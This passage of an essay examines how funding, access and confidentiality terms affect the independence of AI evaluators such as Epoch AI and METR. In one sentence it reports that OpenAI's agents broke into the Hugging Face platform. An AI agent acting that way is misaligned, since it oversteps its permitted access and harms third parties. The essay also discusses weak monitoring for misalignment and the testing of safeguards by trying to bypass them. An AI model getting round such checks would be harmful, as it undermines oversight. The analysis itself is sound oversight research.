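Epoch AI reported the following month, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50, a *holdout set* for which it receives only the questions. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

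Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying, or that it would have their solutions. Some readers and contributors had assumed that no AI company could see the FrontierMath test. A company with the questions and answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whatever changes raise the score. This would help the company even if it never trained a model on the answers, and its competitors could not do the same.

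Epoch's two accounts of the contract differ. In the first, which a member of staff posted in an online discussion, the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch later said that the contract didn't stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts could be true if Epoch could mention "an AI company" but not name OpenAI. According to the first account, Epoch did tell some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI laboratory, without naming it. But that account puts more of the blame on the contract, while the later one makes clear that Epoch could have told every contributor that a company with an interest in the results was paying.

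The accounts also differ on the safeguards. The first describes the holdout set as though it already existed, while the later one says that Epoch was still finalising it. Only the first mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would be reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

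The holdout set provides a partial check. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the other 50, something is wrong. But small sets of problems give noisy scores. For a model that solves a quarter of both sets, the standard error of the difference is:

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)] = 0.067

The two scores would therefore have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The holdout could reveal that a model had memorised the solutions, but it could easily miss a five-point gain from repeated practice.

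Neither account suggests that o3's score was false, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he thought it was legitimate. But because of the secrecy, mathematicians could not make an informed decision about whether to take part, and for a time readers could not know that the test's funder also had an interest in how its models scored. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors and the public about industry funding and data access from the start. It has also accepted a further commission from OpenAI for even harder problems.

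### How METR's terms have changed

METR's publications show how much the terms can vary between companies and from one year to the next.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with GPT-4 and early Claude models | Keep everything secret | Nothing without the company's permission |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence appeared, but not edit the report | Whether important evidence was missing |
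| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October 2026 | Veto the review or cut any part of it | That Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Assessment with access like an employee's, published in November 2026 | Cut non-public information, but not veto the conclusions | Whether Anthropic had cut anything, and whether it mattered |

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asked people not to think of METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR's early evaluations of these models were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the testers could not retrain the model and never had the final version.

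The early 2026 pilot covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces posts in which METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from the omissions it pointed out, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

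Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models and has let METR review fuller versions. Anthropic (2025) said it cut text from the public version of its first such report because the text could help people misuse AI or because its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate, but made the final decision itself.

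These reviews have included criticism. In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In another review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automating AI research.

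The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this without METR.

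Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it made no cuts, and METR changed only minor points in response to the company's comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism from a well-known evaluator, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a little-known university group, because nobody would notice if such a group stayed silent.

### More access and more redactions

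Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive information.

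The first results came out in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers advance faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

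The report written under the better terms was more heavily cut because the embedded team had seen a great deal of internal data, while the October reviewers had seen only a risk report. An evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. The number of cuts is therefore a poor measure of independence. It is more useful to know who decides on the cuts and whether the evaluator may tell readers about them.

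Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that even a trusted evaluator is a poor substitute for public evidence. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A financial auditor checks accounts against established rules, but an AI evaluator has to rely much more on personal judgement. METR's November assessment supports her argument, because METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

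A sharper criticism is that METR depends on the companies it examines. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The article also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access that only Anthropic can give.

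METR has still published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, so its dependence on access has not made it a mouthpiece for the company. The more gradual danger is that an evaluator who expects to need the company's permission next year may choose milder wording or safer questions this year, probably without knowing for certain whether it has done so.

### Misleading findings and missing ones

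Confidentiality can make a published finding misleading or keep a finding from being published at all. Anthropic's August risk report illustrates the first problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

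The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was well below two, or at least sure it was below two. The uncertainty also mattered to the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

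Other researchers can sometimes correct a misleading finding by repeating the test once the model is public, or an evaluator who has seen the private evidence can point out the problem, as METR did here. A missing finding is harder to correct because other researchers don't know to look for it. The hypothetical tester who found the fault in version A may be unable to publish it or to tell anyone that her contract is the reason. Readers therefore can't tell from the published critical reports how many others went unpublished.

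Secrecy can also weaken an evaluator's own checks. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to the model by a codename. This protects the developer and helps METR keep its access, but fewer colleagues can spot a mistake before the report goes out.

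### Testing without permission

Researchers can avoid these contracts by testing models that are already public. They then need no approval to publish, and OpenAI's published terms exempt such results from confidentiality even for testers who have signed an agreement. But anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of use. These typically forbid users to request things like working malware or to bypass the safeguards, which researchers have to do to test how well the safeguards work.

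A company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish a researcher testing its model's safeguards from a criminal, and the company can close her account. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 harmful requests, and she plans to send 5,000. She would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the company bans her after 200 requests, the chance drops to 18%. She would then most likely find no failures, and her report, though accurate, would make the safeguard look better than it is.

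A researcher might worry that the company will sue her for breaking its terms of use. Even if the company would never sue, her university's lawyers may advise against the project, and a doctoral student can't easily risk losing access to the model halfway through a thesis. Terms of use therefore influence which questions academics choose, even if the company never sees a manuscript, and nobody counts the studies that researchers abandon for this reason.

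Some companies offer approved ways to test their safeguards, such as Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to get round them. The company still decides which models and faults the programme covers. Researchers can test open-weight models without risking a ban, but those tests can't show whether the safeguards on a closed product work.

Several researchers have therefore called for a *safe harbour*, a promise by companies not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly. A promise about lawsuits alone would not have helped the researcher in the example, who lost her account but was never sued. She would also need protection against bans, and someone other than the company to decide whether her research was in good faith.

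## What would make alignment and evaluation research independent?

A company that promised not to sue or ban researchers would lose one way to stop an unwelcome study, but it could still cut off funding for the researcher's students or hire her before she finished. *Independence* means freedom from an interested party in five separate respects, each with its own test.

- *Money*: could the researcher carry on if the company stopped giving?
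- *Access*: could she finish if it withdrew its model, data or computing power?
- *Choice of question*: can she ask something it would rather leave alone?
- *Publication*: can she report the answer without its permission?
- *Career*: can she afford to annoy people who might one day employ her?

### Four cases

The table roughly rates four kinds of researcher on their independence from AI companies. The professor's ratings apply if she tests her donor's closed model through an ordinary account.

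| | Money | Access | Choice of question | Publication | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with an unrestricted company gift | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Non-profit evaluator that refuses payment but signs a confidentiality agreement | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Government institute with voluntary access | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Foundation-funded laboratory that uses open-weight models | High | High | High | High | Medium |

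Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a company needs only one way to stop a study. The professor has signed nothing and can publish what she likes, but she could lose the gift next year and her account tomorrow. Tenure protects her salary but not her students'.

The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts a lot of free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for access. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected the design of its early 2026 pilot, which included a "silent exit option" for companies. It sent them the public report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

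The need for access also affects what METR's staff can say. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), they may use only public information when commenting on a company. Outside official statements, they should also avoid sweeping judgements, such as that no company is close to some capability. These rules are a sensible way to keep secrets, but they leave the outsiders who know most about the companies among the least free to discuss them.

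A government institute is publicly funded and, in principle, backed by a legislature, but if access is voluntary, the company still controls the timetable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A government can also have a stake in the results if it hopes the same company will build a data centre in the country.

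The foundation-funded laboratory is the most independent because nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded. But it can't find out how closed models behave, and those may be the ones most people use, so evaluation researchers often learn the least under the most independent arrangement.

Even an evaluator with generous access may get unreliable results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy from the company as much as the company needs it from them. An evaluator who runs her questions on the company's servers may reveal them to the company, which could then use them in training. She also has to trust that the version she tests is the one customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way for her to check this, which is to give each version an identifier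 that reveals nothing else about the model.

### The argument for independent funding

The usual case for independent funding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some important safety questions have answers that could cost a sponsor money.
2. Sponsors steer, select or restrict research in ways that work against those questions.
3. Other funders don't fill the gap.
4. So those questions get too little study.

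AI companies regularly publish faults in their own models, but this shows only that disclosing a fault they can fix does them little harm. Exxon couldn't stop its product from warming the planet, and asbestos companies couldn't make asbestos harmless. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that neither industry disclosed what it had found. They also describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees allege that the company deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality products and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta says any deletions protected minors' privacy. The AI equivalent might be a finding that no known training method reliably stops a model from deceiving people. The argument for independence holds even if only a few research questions could produce findings like that, and it would be surprising if none could.

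There is much less evidence that sponsors act against such questions, and most of it comes from research on heart drugs and tobacco and from surveys of scientists in general. Nobody has measured how often funding from AI companies has led academics to avoid awkward questions.

Social media research comes closer, though its evidence is also debatable. Meta let a group of academics study its effect on the 2020 US election, but every experimental design needed its approval, and the project's own observer called this "independence by permission". One experiment found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The result looked significant by itself (p = 0.015) but not after a correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.076). Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta had used looser standards when it reported benefits, including a threshold of p <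 0.1 in a paper on well-being. However, the correction was good practice, and the well-being paper dates from 2010, before a decade in which social scientists tightened their standards a great deal.

So the second premise is little more than plausible for company money. It is better supported for access, since OpenAI's published contract terms require testers to get its approval before publishing.

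Researchers might quite easily find a sponsor elsewhere for a question that companies avoid. Manifund's estimates of 2026 AI safety funding from foundations and similar funders add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

These funders have their own priorities, though. Most grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds, go towards preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes, so someone who wants to study whether a chatbot makes divorced men lonelier would probably need to apply elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation does list AI's impact on young people among its interests, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which could lose a lot of money if the research found that its products harm them.

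Government priorities also change. The Biden administration spent $267 million over four years on grants to study misinformation, but by late 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that the US government was cutting back or ending such programmes. The international network of government AI safety institutes has dropped "safety" from its name to concentrate on measurement, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, mostly covers tests of what models can do, and leaves tests of how they tend to behave, which matter more for alignment, to possible later publications.

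Even if all three premises hold, they show only that awkward questions get less study than they would without sponsors who have a stake in the answers, and that could still be enough. A question may also be neglected because it is hard to study. Strauss and colleagues found no university papers on addiction to chatbots. Company grants can hardly explain that, but a lack of data on users probably can. The argument is therefore strongest for questions that require a company's data or unreleased models, and more money alone won't answer those.

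### Too few foundations

Philanthropic money can free researchers from depending on companies, but it can also make them depend on one foundation instead. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million of the $554 million that 11 safety funders gave in 2025, or about 72%. Its share in 2026 may be about 56%, or less if its 2026 budget also covers risks other than AI.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient Giving's dominance as a funder to a *monopsony*, a market with a single buyer. He thinks the real test is whether anyone else could become a group's main supporter if Coefficient withdrew, and often nobody could. He has sat in meetings where organisations planning their strategy asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Coefficient can thus steer organisations without doing anything. A dominant funder's blind spots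 also become the field's, and a scandal or financial collapse at that funder could take down dozens of groups at once. Lewars acknowledges that he stands to gain if donors spread their money around, since he runs a fund and advises donors.

He takes seriously the objections that new foundations would hire the few experienced grantmakers away from existing funders and would probably make worse grants at first. If the new foundations all hire people with the same views, they also won't widen the range of opinion in the field.

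Having more funders also raises the chance that one of them will back something harmful, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose each funder, deciding independently, has a 5% chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project and a 40% chance of mistakenly rejecting a good one.

| Number of funders | Chance that somebody funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good one |
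|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 15 | 54% | Almost none |

Three funders look much better than one here, unless harmful projects are extremely harmful. Having 15 looks reckless. Lewars expects fewer than 15 large new funders and hopes they will share their assessments, so that the cautious ones can dissuade one who is too enthusiastic about a project. That would help, but they would also talk each other out of some good projects.

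Coefficient doesn't defend its dominance. It has appealed for company in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

The problem is that the new funders' money will come from the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimates that giving would rise by roughly $40 billion a year if both companies list. Anthropic has since listed.

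Part of this wealth will stay under the companies' control. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, worth around $70 billion at the valuation it was seeking, to a public benefit fund. According to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary US foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns, though Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, warned that non-profits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". A university group that took the fund's money to test Claude would be no more independent than one with a grant from Anthropic itself.

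METR's refusal of donations from AI company staff will get more expensive as those staff get richer. A less strict evaluator could outgrow it.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes more broadly that scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their share prices. Coefficient's grants partly fund Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If AI shares crashed, a lot of safety funding could disappear too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading companies would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a fall might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

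That reply makes sense for research on future systems, but less so for models that hundreds of millions of people would still be using. Donors who hold AI shares also have a reason to prefer good news. Coefficient has tried to address this by promising the proceeds of its own AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation.

### Which remedy repairs what

Seven remedies come up repeatedly. None of them repairs all five respects.

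| Remedy | Money | Access | Choice of question | Publication | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund run at arm's length | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Public research money | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared computing | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Legally required access | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
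| Standard publication terms | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disclosure rules | No | No | No | No | No |

**Pooled funds** stop a donor from rewarding or punishing a particular researcher. The biggest attempt so far is the UK's Alignment Project, and OpenAI says it had no part in choosing the project's grants. But donors can leave, and the AI Security Institute already thinks a repeat in 2026 is unlikely. Researchers who expect to need the pool again therefore still have to care whether its donors are happy.

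*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares several ways for governments to fund evaluation, including writing the tests inside a government institute, writing them jointly with hired experts, and giving grants to outsiders. An institute can use classified information and is the most independent of companies, but it is expensive and does little to build up evaluators elsewhere. Grants leave room for experiments and let several teams check a result, but oversight is weaker. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to do more where a risk is severe and everyone else has mixed incentives. Governments also need to choose carefully whom they fund, because rewarding output that a company paid for can worsen a bias.

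Nvidia's pledge to British safety research is the largest recent example of shared computing, and it is too new to have results. It replaces academics' dependence on the companies that make models with dependence on Nvidia, which also profits from AI sales.

Other proposals would reserve computing power for safety research inside AI companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several, including OpenAI's 2023 pledge to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. This might produce more safety research, but the company would still choose the questions. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had kept such a pledge, because safety research can look much like research that makes models more capable.

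**Required access.** The European Union has gone furthest here. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't spell out what is appropriate, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- *Level 1*: evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. This might do for a minor update.
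- *Level 2*: they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information. This suits a big jump in ability.
- *Level 3*: they can examine everything and retrain the model. This suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The evaluators who got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why time belongs in the rule as well.

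Social media research shows how voluntary access to company data can fail. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data, and had published several papers before it emerged that a large share of users was missing. During the 2020 election study, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling readers of the first papers, so the academics were studying a platform with less harmful content than usual. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. The EU's Digital Services Act now lays the groundwork for a legal right to platform data, though in late 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it was too early to judge its effectiveness. Such a right would also be of little use unless someone could check that the data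 are complete.

Giving outside evaluators deep access to a model creates security risks. An evaluator with a version that answers any request could use it for a cyberattack, or lose it to someone who would. A competitor can use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs, reading rooms and access through an interface that never hands over the model itself. They are probably right for a few professional evaluators, but the risk grows with the number of teams. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one such leak among 20 teams would be 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), so deep access for every interested university looks unwise.

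Academics who test companies' systems have reason to worry about legal action. Facebook threatened New York University's Ad Observatory over data it collected without the company's permission, and X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after a critical report. A safe harbour protecting researchers from such action would cost public funders almost nothing. The companies would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

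METR's pilot is a decent model for a standard contract on publication. Companies could keep secrets out of the report but not edit it, and METR could tell readers if anything important was missing. A standard contract would help small university groups most, since they have little bargaining power. Some companies would respond by refusing to let outsiders in, so the terms would work far better alongside a legal duty to give access.

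**Disclosure.** Declaring a tie doesn't remove it, so disclosure is marked "no" in every column, but it does help readers allow for the other problems. Besides audits, Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to keep a shared database of conflicts and retract papers whose authors hide conflicts. They also want companies to reveal at least which experiments they have run on users, though companies could respond by running fewer studies of harm.

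Careers are the hardest part to fix. At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the largest safety funder, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI progress at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Neither move was improper, and both employers presumably gained from the expertise. But in a field this small, researchers may soon be applying for jobs with people whose work they have criticised. A ban on moving between evaluators and companies for a year or two would reduce the temptation to soften their criticism, but it would also drive away people who could earn several times as much by going straight to a company. Long contracts and permanent university posts would do less damage but cost much more than a ban.
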